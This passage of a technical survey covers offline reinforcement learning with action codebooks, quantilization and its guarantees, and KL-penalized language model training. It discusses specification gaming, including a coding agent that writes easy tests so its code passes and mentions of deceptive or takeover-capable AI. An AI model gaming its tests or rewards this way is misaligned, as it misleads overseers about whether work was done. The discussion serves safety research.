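These calculations are hardest when actions are continuous, like the movements of a robot's joints. The learner can't list every movement, so it has to estimate penalties from a sample. Dividing each joint's range into a few settings doesn't help much, because a robot hand with 24 joints and three settings per joint would still have about 280 billion actions.

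Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Action-Quantized Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Skill Learning*, instead learn a short list of actions from the record. They start from the observation that in any one situation, people usually do only a few different things. Their system has three parts:

1. An encoder takes a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that someone took there, and turns them into a list of numbers, $z$.
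2. A codebook holds a small number of such lists, called entries. The system finds the entry $e_k$ closest to $z$, and its number, $k$, becomes the action's label.
3. A decoder takes the situation and the entry, and reconstructs the movement.

The three parts learn together by minimizing

$$-\log p(a \mid s, e_k) + \lVert \bar z - e_k \rVert^2 + \lVert z - \bar e_k \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the decoder reproduces the original movement accurately. Of the other two, one pulls the entry toward the encoder's output, and the other pulls that output toward the entry. In each of these two terms, a bar marks the quantity that training holds fixed. After training, the learner chooses only among the numbered entries, and the decoder converts the chosen entry into movement.

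Because the decoder also receives the situation as input, entry 7 can mean closing the gripper in one place and lifting the arm in another. This lets the codebook be short. In one test, codebooks of 16 to 128 entries gave broadly similar results. When the researchers made the codebook independent of the situation, IQL's average score on three walking and running datasets fell from 47 to 7. The drawback of using the situation is that the labels have no fixed meaning, so a person can't read the codebook as a list of things the robot might do.

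With a finite list, the learner can compute CQL's penalty exactly. For a situation $s$ where a person took action $a$, this version of the penalty is

$$\log \sum_{i} e^{Q(s,a_i)} - Q(s,a)$$

where the sum runs over all the entries. Suppose there are three, with estimated values of 1, 2 and 5, and the person took the one worth 2. The penalty is 5.07 − 2, or 3.07, and the quickest way to reduce it is to lower the estimate of 5. If a learner with continuous actions happened to sample only the first two, it would calculate a penalty of 0.31 and see little wrong.

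Luo and colleagues observed errors of this kind in a simple maze with three demonstrations. The sampled penalty drifted from its true value as the learner's performance collapsed, while the learner with a codebook stayed stable. They acknowledge that more tuning might have prevented the collapse.

Luo and colleagues note that the penalty also equals the loss used in behavior cloning, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner would choose what the person chose. That probability comes from the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$. The penalty therefore pushes the estimated values toward ones that would explain the person's choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning with the codebook as the choice set. It lowers an option's value even if that option was never available to the person.

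On Robomimic, a set of five simulated robot-arm tasks with 200 successful human demonstrations each, the codebook raised IQL's average success rate from 24% to 47% and CQL's from 17% to 43%. But it also raised the success rate of behavior cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions, from 23% to 42%. With the codebook, choosing actions by their estimated value added only 1 to 5 percentage points over copying. Robomimic's creators had already reached 64% with a carefully tuned version of behavior cloning that didn't use this codebook.

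Luo and colleagues warn that if actions are divided too coarsely, one entry can cover both familiar and unfamiliar actions. If a gentle grip that people used shares an entry with a crushing grip that nobody used, a constraint on the entry can't exclude the crushing grip, much as the label "drive" covered both slow and fast driving. The decoder offers some protection because it learned to reproduce only recorded movements. But if people steered around an obstacle on both sides and one entry covers both paths, a decoder that reconstructs their average steers into the obstacle.

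### Movements that look human

Some researchers build a codebook mainly to make an agent act like a person. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, extended Luo and colleagues' method from single actions to sequences of up to nine actions. A simulated hand had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball, with 25 human demonstrations of each task. The agents could also practice in simulation, but those with a codebook could use only the sequences in it.

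Guo and colleagues measured how closely the agents' movements matched people's, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a person scores 1. For RLPD, the strongest learning algorithm, the codebook raised the average similarity of the situations the agent passed through from 0.10 to 0.56. RLPD's average success rate fell from 68% to 52%, and its success rate on the hammer task fell from 100% to 56%. The two weaker algorithms succeeded more often with the codebook, probably because combining useful sequences was easier than discovering them from single movements.

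In the door task, the codebook excluded a way of opening the door that worked but that people found strange. Without the codebook, the RLPD agent pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled, without ever gripping it properly. This opened the door almost every time. With the codebook, the agent gripped the handle, turned it and pulled, and succeeded about as often.

Nineteen evaluators watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and had to say which showed the person. They mistook the RLPD agent for the person 39% of the time when it used a codebook and 24% of the time when it did not. Random guessing would have produced a figure of 50%. Each percentage comes from only 76 judgments, so the improvement is only just larger than chance would explain.

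In a second test, the evaluators chose the more human-like of two videos, and sometimes both showed agents. The RLPD agent with a codebook won 71% of its comparisons, and people won 74%. Many of the agent's wins were against less human-like agents, so the similar win rates don't show that it was nearly as human-like as people. In the first test, which compared the agent with people directly, people still had a clear advantage.

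Familiar movements can make a robot easier to predict for people working next to it. But the evaluators judged how the hand opened the door, not whether anyone wanted it open. Guo and colleagues note that human-like agents could help people cheat in competitive games.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

In some tests, a learner kept close to its data has behaved well even with the wrong reward function. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the recorded behavior and behavior cloning, and occasionally better than agents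 trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues explain the result by two things that work together. The first is pessimism, which leads the algorithms to assume the worst about anything outside the record. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to never leaving the support of the data}$$

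where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the long-run value of policy $\pi$ under the wrong reward $\tilde r$. The second is a bias in the data. Each recording stopped when the robot fell, so the longest recordings showed the best hopping, and the only way to stay within the record for long was to stay upright.

Suppose the wrong reward is −1 for every step and the discount factor is 0.9. Hopping forever is then worth −10. If a fall ended the episode, a robot that fell after three steps would get −2.71, so falling would be the better choice. But a pessimistic learner that assumes −2 for every step outside the record expects −17.3 from falling, so it keeps hopping. This result depends on how the data presents a fall. Before training on wrong rewards in the hopping and walking tasks, Li and colleagues removed the final steps in which the robot fell, so falls lay outside the record instead of appearing in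 it as endings worth zero.

When the data lacked a helpful bias, the effect weakened or disappeared. In a running task where every recording lasted 1,000 steps however well the robot ran, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behavior. They also did worse than agents with true rewards when the data came from many different policies, because many behaviors then stayed within the data and the reward determined which one the agents learned. More varied data usually helps, but it makes errors in the reward more harmful.

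Safety designers can use this deliberately. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from a safety benchmark's data and ran ordinary algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to the best specialized methods, except that the agents still behaved unsafely in tasks involving moving in a circle. Someone who can recognize unsafe behavior but can't write a good reward function could protect people this way.

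The hopping agents behaved similarly under a reward and its opposite, so it is hard to say that they learned the designer's values from the reward. If only one policy stays within the recorded data, an agent confined to that data will follow it under any reward function, just as a driver with one available road takes it whatever she prefers. Much of the agents' apparent good judgment came from the people who chose what to record and when to stop. If those people had kept only the moments before accidents, an agent that stayed within the data would have headed for an accident. Li and colleagues warn that when the data is biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward won't produce the right behavior.

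They propose measuring how much the data contributes by training agents on wrong rewards as a check. If $J^*$ is the best achievable performance and $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ are the true performances of agents trained on the three wrong rewards, the estimated helpful bias is

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\, 0\}}$$

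If the best possible score is 100 and the worst of the three agents scores 80, the result is 5. If the worst agent scores 20, the result is 1.25. The same check would be useful for any claim that a system has learned people's values from their demonstrations. When the result is high, good performance on the task is weak evidence that the system's reward function is right.

### What an untried action is worth

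A learner constrained to demonstrated actions has a reason to avoid an action that nobody took, but no information about what that action is worth. It would behave the same way whether the unseen action in the first example was worth 0 or 10. The constraint is reasonable when a mistake could be disastrous and the recorded actions are good enough. It is less reasonable when a surgical robot learns from surgeons who have never washed their hands, because the constraint would keep the robot from washing too.

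The same caution leads to errors if someone reads the learner's value estimates as a record of the driver's preferences. A pessimistic learner would give the unpaved track a low value just because the driver never took it, whatever her reason. An engineer should therefore apply the penalty when the car chooses a route, but leave it out when estimating what the driver likes.

Learning the value of an untried action requires new information. In *Supported Policy Optimization*, agents first learned six mazes from a fixed record, then practiced for a million steps while the researchers gradually reduced the constraint keeping them close to recorded actions to a fifth of its original strength. The average score rose from 61 to 95. Practice carries little risk in a simulated maze, but for a track that might be flooded, it would be safer to ask the driver why she never takes it.

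## Quantilization and its guarantee

An engineer may want a car to drive somewhat better than people do, with little risk of disaster, but be unable to ask people about every action they avoid. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called quantilization for this situation. A quantilizer ranks the actions people take by a proxy reward and picks at random from the top few percent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a person and a maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest proxy reward.

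The designer supplies a proxy reward $U$, a base distribution $D$ and a fraction $q$. The quantilizer sorts the actions by $U$ and works down from the top until the actions it has kept make up a fraction $q$ of the base distribution. It then chooses among those in proportion to how often people take them:

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is above the cutoff} \\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cutoff} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is below the cutoff} \end{cases}$$

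At $q = 1$, a quantilizer imitates $D$. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to the support of $D$. The fraction $q$ is a share of the probability under $D$, not of the number of listed actions, so painting half the buses blue makes no difference, because the two colors share the probability that the single bus option had before.

In the earlier driving example, 10% of drivers merge well, 0.1% run red lights, and the learner wrongly scores running a light above stopping. A quantilizer with a $q$ of 10% always merges well, because the good mergers are exactly the top tenth. At the light, its top tenth consists of the 0.1% of drivers who run it and 9.9% who stop, so it runs 1% of red lights. The support constraint did better at the light, but if 2% of drivers ran it, the support constraint would let the learner run it every time, while the quantilizer would run it 20% of the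 time.

### Why the loss is limited

A quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is in the base distribution:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

The two sides are equal for actions above the cutoff, and the left side is zero for actions below it. The action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which can't exceed $D(a)/q$ because the actions at or above the cutoff make up at least a fraction $q$ of the base distribution.

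Now let $c(a)$ be a cost of each action that the proxy reward misses, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

Suppose that once in 10,000 times people take an action that does 1,000 units of hidden harm, and that nothing else they do causes any. The expected harm each time they act is 0.1 units, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has an expected harm of at most 10. It reaches that limit only if the proxy ranks the harmful action in the top 1%, and it then takes the action 1% of the time. A maximizer whose proxy ranks that action first takes it every time and does 1,000 units of harm each time.

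The designer doesn't need to know which action is harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is probably safe even if nobody can tell whether a particular apple is good, whereas a strong optimizer may choose only among bad ones.

No other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher proxy reward. If a strategy makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as people do, and all the hidden cost lies in that action, its expected cost will exceed the limit. A strategy that stays within the limit for every possible cost must therefore cap each action at $1/q$ times its probability among people. A quantilizer scores highest under that cap because it gives the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

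A learner with a KL penalty also spreads its choices across several actions, but how much more likely it makes an action depends on the action's score. With a penalty weight of 1, the learner at the red light drives on 2% of the time if it estimates the value of driving on at 5, and almost every time if it estimates the value at 20. The quantilizer would drive on 1% of the time in both cases, because it uses only the ranking of the actions.

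### When another strategy has a better guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when a designer should prefer a quantilizer. (Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated reward while failing to do what the designer wanted.) Carey writes the true value of an action as the proxy reward plus an unstated value $I$, which may be positive or negative. The demonstrations are adequate to level $k$ if

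$$\mathbb{E}_D[I(a)] \ge -k$$

In other words, what people do themselves loses at most $k$ on average in ways that the proxy misses. If no action's unstated value exceeds some limit $m \ge 0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U + I] \ge \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,m$$

When $m$ is 0, the proxy can overrate an action but never underrate it, and the bound is Taylor's. With $k = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$, the loss is at most 10. When $m$ is 1, the bound rises to 109, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in people's average. If almost everything people do has a hidden benefit of 1, an action they take once in 10,000 times can have a hidden harm of nearly 11,000 and still leave the average at −0.1. The quantilizer may take that action 1% of the time, for an expected loss of about 110, and the hidden benefits of its other actions offset only about 1 of that.

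A proxy that counts the patients a doctor sees in a day might miss most of the good the doctor does in long appointments, and a quantilizer would favor days without such appointments. If hidden benefits like these have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

The best strategy therefore depends on how good or bad the unstated value of an action can be:

| Unstated value of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
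|---|---|
| No better than a fixed limit, but possibly terrible | A quantilizer, with a suitable $q$ |
| No worse than a fixed limit, but possibly wonderful | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| Possibly wonderful and possibly terrible | Imitating |

For the second row, suppose people average 5 on the proxy, the best action scores 8, and $k$ is 0.1. If the unstated value never falls below −2, maximizing guarantees 6 and imitation guarantees only 4.9. If the unstated value can fall to −10, maximizing guarantees only −2, so imitation is better. Carey proves that no other strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two.

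In the third row, any strategy other than exact imitation takes some action more often than people do and another less often. If the first action had a huge hidden harm and the second a huge hidden benefit, the two could cancel out in people's average but would not cancel out in the strategy's.

If harms have no limit, a strategy also loses its guarantee when it uses an action that people never take, because the average harm of people's actions doesn't show how harmful that action is. Continuous actions make this worse, because any exact movement of a robot arm has a probability of zero. Carey concludes that an agent that settles on one movement has no guarantee, even if it chose the movement by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to people.

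Imitation can be the best choice even under the conditions that suit a quantilizer. Suppose people's actions average 5 on the proxy, with the top 10% averaging 8 and the top 1% averaging 9. With $m = 0$ and $k = 0.1$, imitation guarantees 4.9, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ guarantees 7, and one with $q = 0.01$ guarantees −1. If $k$ is 0.5, the guarantees fall to 4.5, 3 and −41, so the designer should imitate. Quantilizing is worthwhile when some actions that people take fairly often score much better than average.

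Choosing $q$ well requires knowing $k$, and *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate $k$. A designer who doesn't know $k$ can keep lowering $q$ and see the proxy reward improve, but may get no warning of the growing risk before something fails.

In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey doubts that the favorable conditions hold for a general, autonomous system. Such a system's actions could have enormous good or bad effects far in the future, so only imitation would have a guarantee. Carey leaves the question open for narrower tasks, but requires that doing somewhat better than a person be good enough, that the proxy and the demonstrations together contain everything important, and that the system not make rare but enormous benefits any rarer.

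### Three simulated tasks

Carey tested the method on three tasks in which the proxy reward leaves out something the designer wants:

| Task | What the designer wants | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | A car that quickly reaches the finish line | How far to the right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | A one-legged robot that hops forward without falling | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
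| Video Pinball | A high score without a certain trick | The score | Used the trick, which traps the ball between two bumpers |

The demonstrations were 901 human runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked whole runs by the proxy reward and trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction $q$, with $q$ ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. An imitator learned from all the runs, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy.

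The quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true objective in all three tasks. They clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

The pattern also doesn't match the theory, because quantilizing helped most in Hopper, where the guarantee didn't apply. Only Video Pinball met the guarantee's condition, since the unstated part of its reward was a penalty and so could never be positive. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the theorem describes an exact quantilizer, whereas each network learned from a limited sample of runs and copied them imperfectly. The top 1% of runs was about 38 in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering $q$ didn't reliably raise the proxy reward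 either, so there was little improvement to weigh against the risk.

These results are good evidence that copying people can be safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but much weaker evidence that copying only the best runs is better than copying all of them.

### What the demonstrations have to carry

A quantilizer stays close to people's behavior instead of inferring the values that its proxy reward leaves out. This approach assumes that people's behavior already respects those values, so that staying close to it will mostly respect them too. Carey makes this a condition on the teacher, who has to demonstrate any required behavior that the reward function omits. *When to use quantilization* argues that the condition is reasonable, because a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes that they often make themselves.

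The surgeons who never washed their hands didn't meet this condition. A quantilizer that learned from them might make things worse, for instance if it used speed as its proxy and the fastest operations were the dirtiest.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes a similar limit for language models that generate several answers, remove those that fail a safety filter and keep the highest-scoring remaining answer. A bound relative to the filtered answers restricts how much the final choice can amplify the filter's errors, but it does not remove unsafe answers that the filter let through.

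If the designer relies on the demonstrations, they don't have to work out why the driver never took the unpaved track. The car won't take it either, so a quantilizer's guarantee is the same whatever her reason was.

### Where the base distribution comes from

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a trustworthy person might do. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers training a model on human behavior instead. Given a prompt saying that a good person wants to accomplish some task, a language model trained on human text could continue with that person's plan. Jermyn points out that the model might instead produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good, which fits the prompt equally well.

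A learned model can also be wrong about how rare an action is, and the cap applies to the model's estimate, not the true frequency. If a person does something once in a million times but the model's estimate is once in a thousand, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may do it 10% of the time. Staying close to a learned imitator is therefore weaker protection than staying close to the person, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) emphasizes.

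The base distribution may also change once people know how a system will use it. A reader of *When to use quantilization* gives the example of paying teachers based on their students' test scores. A school could hire at random from teachers whose students' scores pass a threshold, and this would work if few of them had inflated their results. But teachers who knew about the threshold would have a reason to teach to the test, and Carey replies that nothing in the theory limits how far they would go.

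Quantilizers also have trouble improving on predictable people. Suppose a very accurate model assigns a 99.9% probability to a driver taking her usual route. Even if all her alternatives are better, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes the usual route 90% of the time, because the alternatives make up only a tenth of the top 1%. Lowering $q$ to 0.001 would make it always choose an alternative, but the expected cost could then be as much as 1,000 times hers.

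The designer could respond by asking what the driver would have done in slightly different circumstances, such as after hearing the routes in another order. This could add reasonable options, because many of the plans people don't follow are ones they never thought of rather than ones they rejected. But it could also add mistakes. If the designer imagines the driver tired or distracted, the base distribution will include what she does in that state, and the quantilizer may select those actions if the proxy scores them highly. Pooling many drivers carries a similar risk, because the pool includes the reckless ones. Either way, the designer has to judge which variations in behavior to trust, because the theorem doesn't specify them.

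### Whether more capability means more danger

According to Jermyn, a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the same extent that it is more capable. A model that imitates a good person is unlikely to take over the world, but it is also unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Asking for an exceptionally able biologist, and then for that biologist's best idea, makes a useful answer more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to imitate someone whose invention has terrible side effects, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

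But the two don't always grow at the same rate. In the merging example, a $q$ of 10% raises the proxy reward from 1.1 to 2, the most that any driver achieves, while the expected hidden cost can grow at most tenfold. Lowering $q$ to 1% wouldn't increase the reward any further, but it would raise the limit on the cost to a hundredfold. When people already do a task well fairly often, a quantilizer can get most of the benefit at moderate risk. Jermyn's argument is stronger for tasks that almost nobody can do. If only one answer in a billion solves the chemistry problem, $q$ has to be about one in a billion, and with an average hidden cost of 0.1, the expected cost could then be as high as 100 million.

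A reply to Jermyn's post argues that comparing quantilizers with the underlying model misses their purpose, which is to be safer than maximizers when the training data is safe and the task requires little selection. The greater concern in the reply is that the training data won't be safe to begin with.

Taylor's theorem allows a single action to have an arbitrarily high hidden cost, as long as people take it rarely enough to keep their average cost low. Another reply therefore overstates the requirement when it claims that the guarantee fails unless every action's hidden cost is limited. Jermyn doubts that designers will find useful limits on the cost, and this doubt applies to the average as well, because a disaster that happens once in a million times would be missing from most records but could still account for nearly all of the expected cost.

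MIRI mentions a possible way around the trade-off, which Taylor calls targeted impact. The designer would require the quantilizer to have a low impact only in a restricted area that the designer specifies. Jermyn could not see how the resulting procedure would differ from ordinary quantilization.

Selection also takes computing power. The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw $N$ actions from the base distribution and take the best. No action becomes more than $N$ times likelier than it was under the base distribution, since it has only $N$ chances to appear. Matching a $q$ of one in a thousand takes about a thousand samples per decision, and halving $q$ doubles that number. Jermyn suspects that training a larger model for longer would achieve the same ability with less computing power. A developer could also train a second model on the selected answers to avoid repeating the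 search for each decision, but that model would only approximate a quantilizer.

### Ordinary steps that make an unusual plan

The cap applies to whatever the designer counts as one action. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately at $q = 0.1$, each step can become ten times as likely, and the whole sequence can become $10^{10}$, or ten billion, times as likely.

Suppose a trader sells a large block of shares on one day in ten, independently of what happened the day before. The chance that the trader sells on ten given days in a row is about one in ten billion. A program that quantilizes each day's decision at $q = 0.1$, with a proxy that ranks selling first, is certain to sell on all ten days. Each sale is ordinary, but ten in a row might crash the price. A program that quantilized whole ten-day plans at $q = 0.1$ would have at most a one in a billion chance of selling on all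 ten days.

Choosing among whole plans restores the guarantee but gives up much of the improvement. Choosing step by step while keeping the total factor at 10 would require a $q$ of about 0.79 at each step, which means discarding only the worst 21% of what people do. Complete plans are also harder to sample and score than single steps, particularly when the plan has to respond to events.

A designer could keep $q$ at 0.1 for every step if the hidden harms of the steps added up. Each step would then do at most ten times the harm it does when people take it, and the same limit would hold for the total. Assuming that harms add up may be reasonable for ten unrelated deliveries, but it is wrong for the ten sales, where almost all of the harm comes from the combination. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

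The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how finely the vocabulary divides behavior into actions. If a language model quantilizes each token at $q = 0.5$, an answer can become up to about a thousand times more likely in a language where it takes 10 tokens, and up to about a billion times more likely in one where it takes 30. Quantilizing the whole answer at $q = 0.5$ would at most double its probability in either language.

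A plan may also include building another machine. A satisficer accepts any action that is good enough, and people have long objected that building a maximizer might be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this problem if its base distribution gives very low probability to handing a decision to a maximizer. How low that probability is depends on whose behavior the distribution describes, since software engineers write optimizing programs every day. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers, so the cap may be lost if the agent redesigns itself.

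### The price in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses quantilizers among several ways to limit optimization. It doesn't expect them to be worthwhile as a safety measure, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, even where strong optimization would be harmless, and so reduce its performance too much. This prediction was largely untested in frontier AI systems, where researchers had tried few of these methods. Carey's results are consistent with it, since most of the quantilizers did no better than imitation.

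Google DeepMind sees more promise in limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, and in having an overseer approve each step. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests could learn to write easy ones so that its code will pass them. If training instead rewards the tests only for how useful they look to the overseer, the agent has no incentive to make them easy for its code to pass. This method has worked in experiments with language models, but *MONA* (2025) acknowledges that it comes with no guarantee. An agent could still stumble on a multi-step trick, though that is less dangerous than searching for one.

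*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for accepting a loss of performance. Its reasons are that developers can neither specify their goals exactly nor train a system that satisfies them exactly, that strong optimization will exploit the difference, and that limiting optimization contains the risk. The two positions are compatible if the right amount of optimization depends on the stakes. A company that recommends films has little reason to accept a quantilizer's lower performance in exchange for its caution, but the operator of a power station might have reason to do so.

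More recent theory keeps an agent's behavior close to human conduct without capping each action. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent to believe that a very large loss is possible, although its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has much to lose from an unfamiliar scheme. Whenever its predicted value drops below a fixed threshold, a human mentor or other trusted policy takes over.

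They prove that the agent eventually does about as well on average as its best mentor, while asking for guidance less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own policy never causes an event before a mentor has caused it, provided the event has a short description that a computer can check, perhaps "the share price fell by half". This guarantee covers the agent's whole history, so it doesn't weaken as a plan gets longer, as a step-by-step quantilizer's does. But once a mentor has caused an event, such as a market crash, the theorem doesn't limit how often the agent may cause it, whereas a quantilizer over whole plans would still have to keep such crashes rare.

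## Language models held close to human text

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any action can become than it was under a base distribution. Developers of language models usually rely on a softer restraint. They train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score higher. Many add a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, which serves as the base distribution.

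### What the penalty does

For a given prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and, as in DPO, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the policy's own answers. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

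$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the formula that DPO starts from. This formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward is.

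In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy would write the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward matched people's preferences perfectly.

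For example, a base model might answer a math question wrongly 90% of the time, correctly by a familiar method 9% of the time, and correctly by an unusual method 1% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policies are:

| Penalty weight | Wrong | Correct, familiar method | Correct, unusual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 55% | 41% | 4.5% |
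| $\lambda = 0.1$ | Under 0.1% | 90% | 10% |

The familiar method stays nine times as common as the unusual one because both earn the same reward. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that real training tends to concentrate on fewer answers than this ideal, and that developers don't always use an explicit penalty. The trained model usually stays fairly close to the base model anyway, because training starts there and rarely runs to completion.

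### Texts that are possible but never appear

In principle, the rule that a zero probability stays zero excludes almost no text. A language model computes a score for every token and uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities, so every token, and every text the model has room to write, has a probability above zero. In practice, that probability can be too small for anyone ever to see the model write the text. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of one half, the whole proof has a probability of about one in $10^{301}$.

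Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore separate this nominal support from what a model can produce in practice. If $s(x)$ is the probability that one answer to question $x$ is correct, the question is within the model's practical reach when

$$s(x) > \epsilon$$

for some small threshold $\epsilon$. They estimate this by drawing $n$ answers and counting the question as solved if at least one is correct, which happens with probability $1 - (1 - s(x))^n$. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, one can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700, but not that the chance is zero.

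They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They gave a model the same questions before and after this training, with the same number of attempts, and sorted the questions by which version solved them. In their main comparisons, models had between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question, depending on the task. The sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

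| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 (1.5) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

ProRL v2 gained 48 questions and lost 175. Chance is a poor explanation for more than three times as many losses as gains, because chance alone would produce about as many of each. It could still change how an individual question is classified if a model solves that question only about once in 8,000 attempts.

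The training still made the models much more useful to a person who asks a question only once. On one set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, although both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They used pass@$k$, the share of questions a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning led at $k = 1$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one set of math questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$.

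Lucky guesses complicate these comparisons. On AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics contest, ProRL's starting model solved 93% of the questions within 8,192 attempts per question, and the earlier ProRL solved 83%. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 8,192 times per question would get nearly all of them right. Training made ProRL's final answers much less varied, so it would get fewer questions right by luck.

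Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the AIME questions that models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six questions they could judge clearly. A program is also unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and base models overtook trained ones on programming problems too. Guessing may exaggerate the losses, but it probably doesn't account for all of them.

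The penalty doesn't explain the losses well either. If training reached the ideal policy for every question, the chance of a correct answer would rise on all of them, and Wu and colleagues prove that expected pass@$k$ could not then fall for any $k$. The losses must come from real training departing from the formula. One likely cause is that all questions share the same network, so a habit that helps with most of them can displace an approach that a few need.

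Supervised training, which teaches a model to copy worked solutions, did better on this measure. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same math dataset with each method and gave each version 256 attempts per question. On a set of 675 olympiad problems, the supervised version gained 49 and lost 25, while the version trained by reinforcement learning gained 25 and lost 61. On another set, the reinforcement learning version scored 41% at the first attempt and 55% after 256, compared with 36% and 67% for the supervised version. Supervised training can show a model solutions it would almost never write, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the model producing them in its own attempts. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could learn new patterns of reasoning by copying a stronger model.

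### How rare steps become new skills

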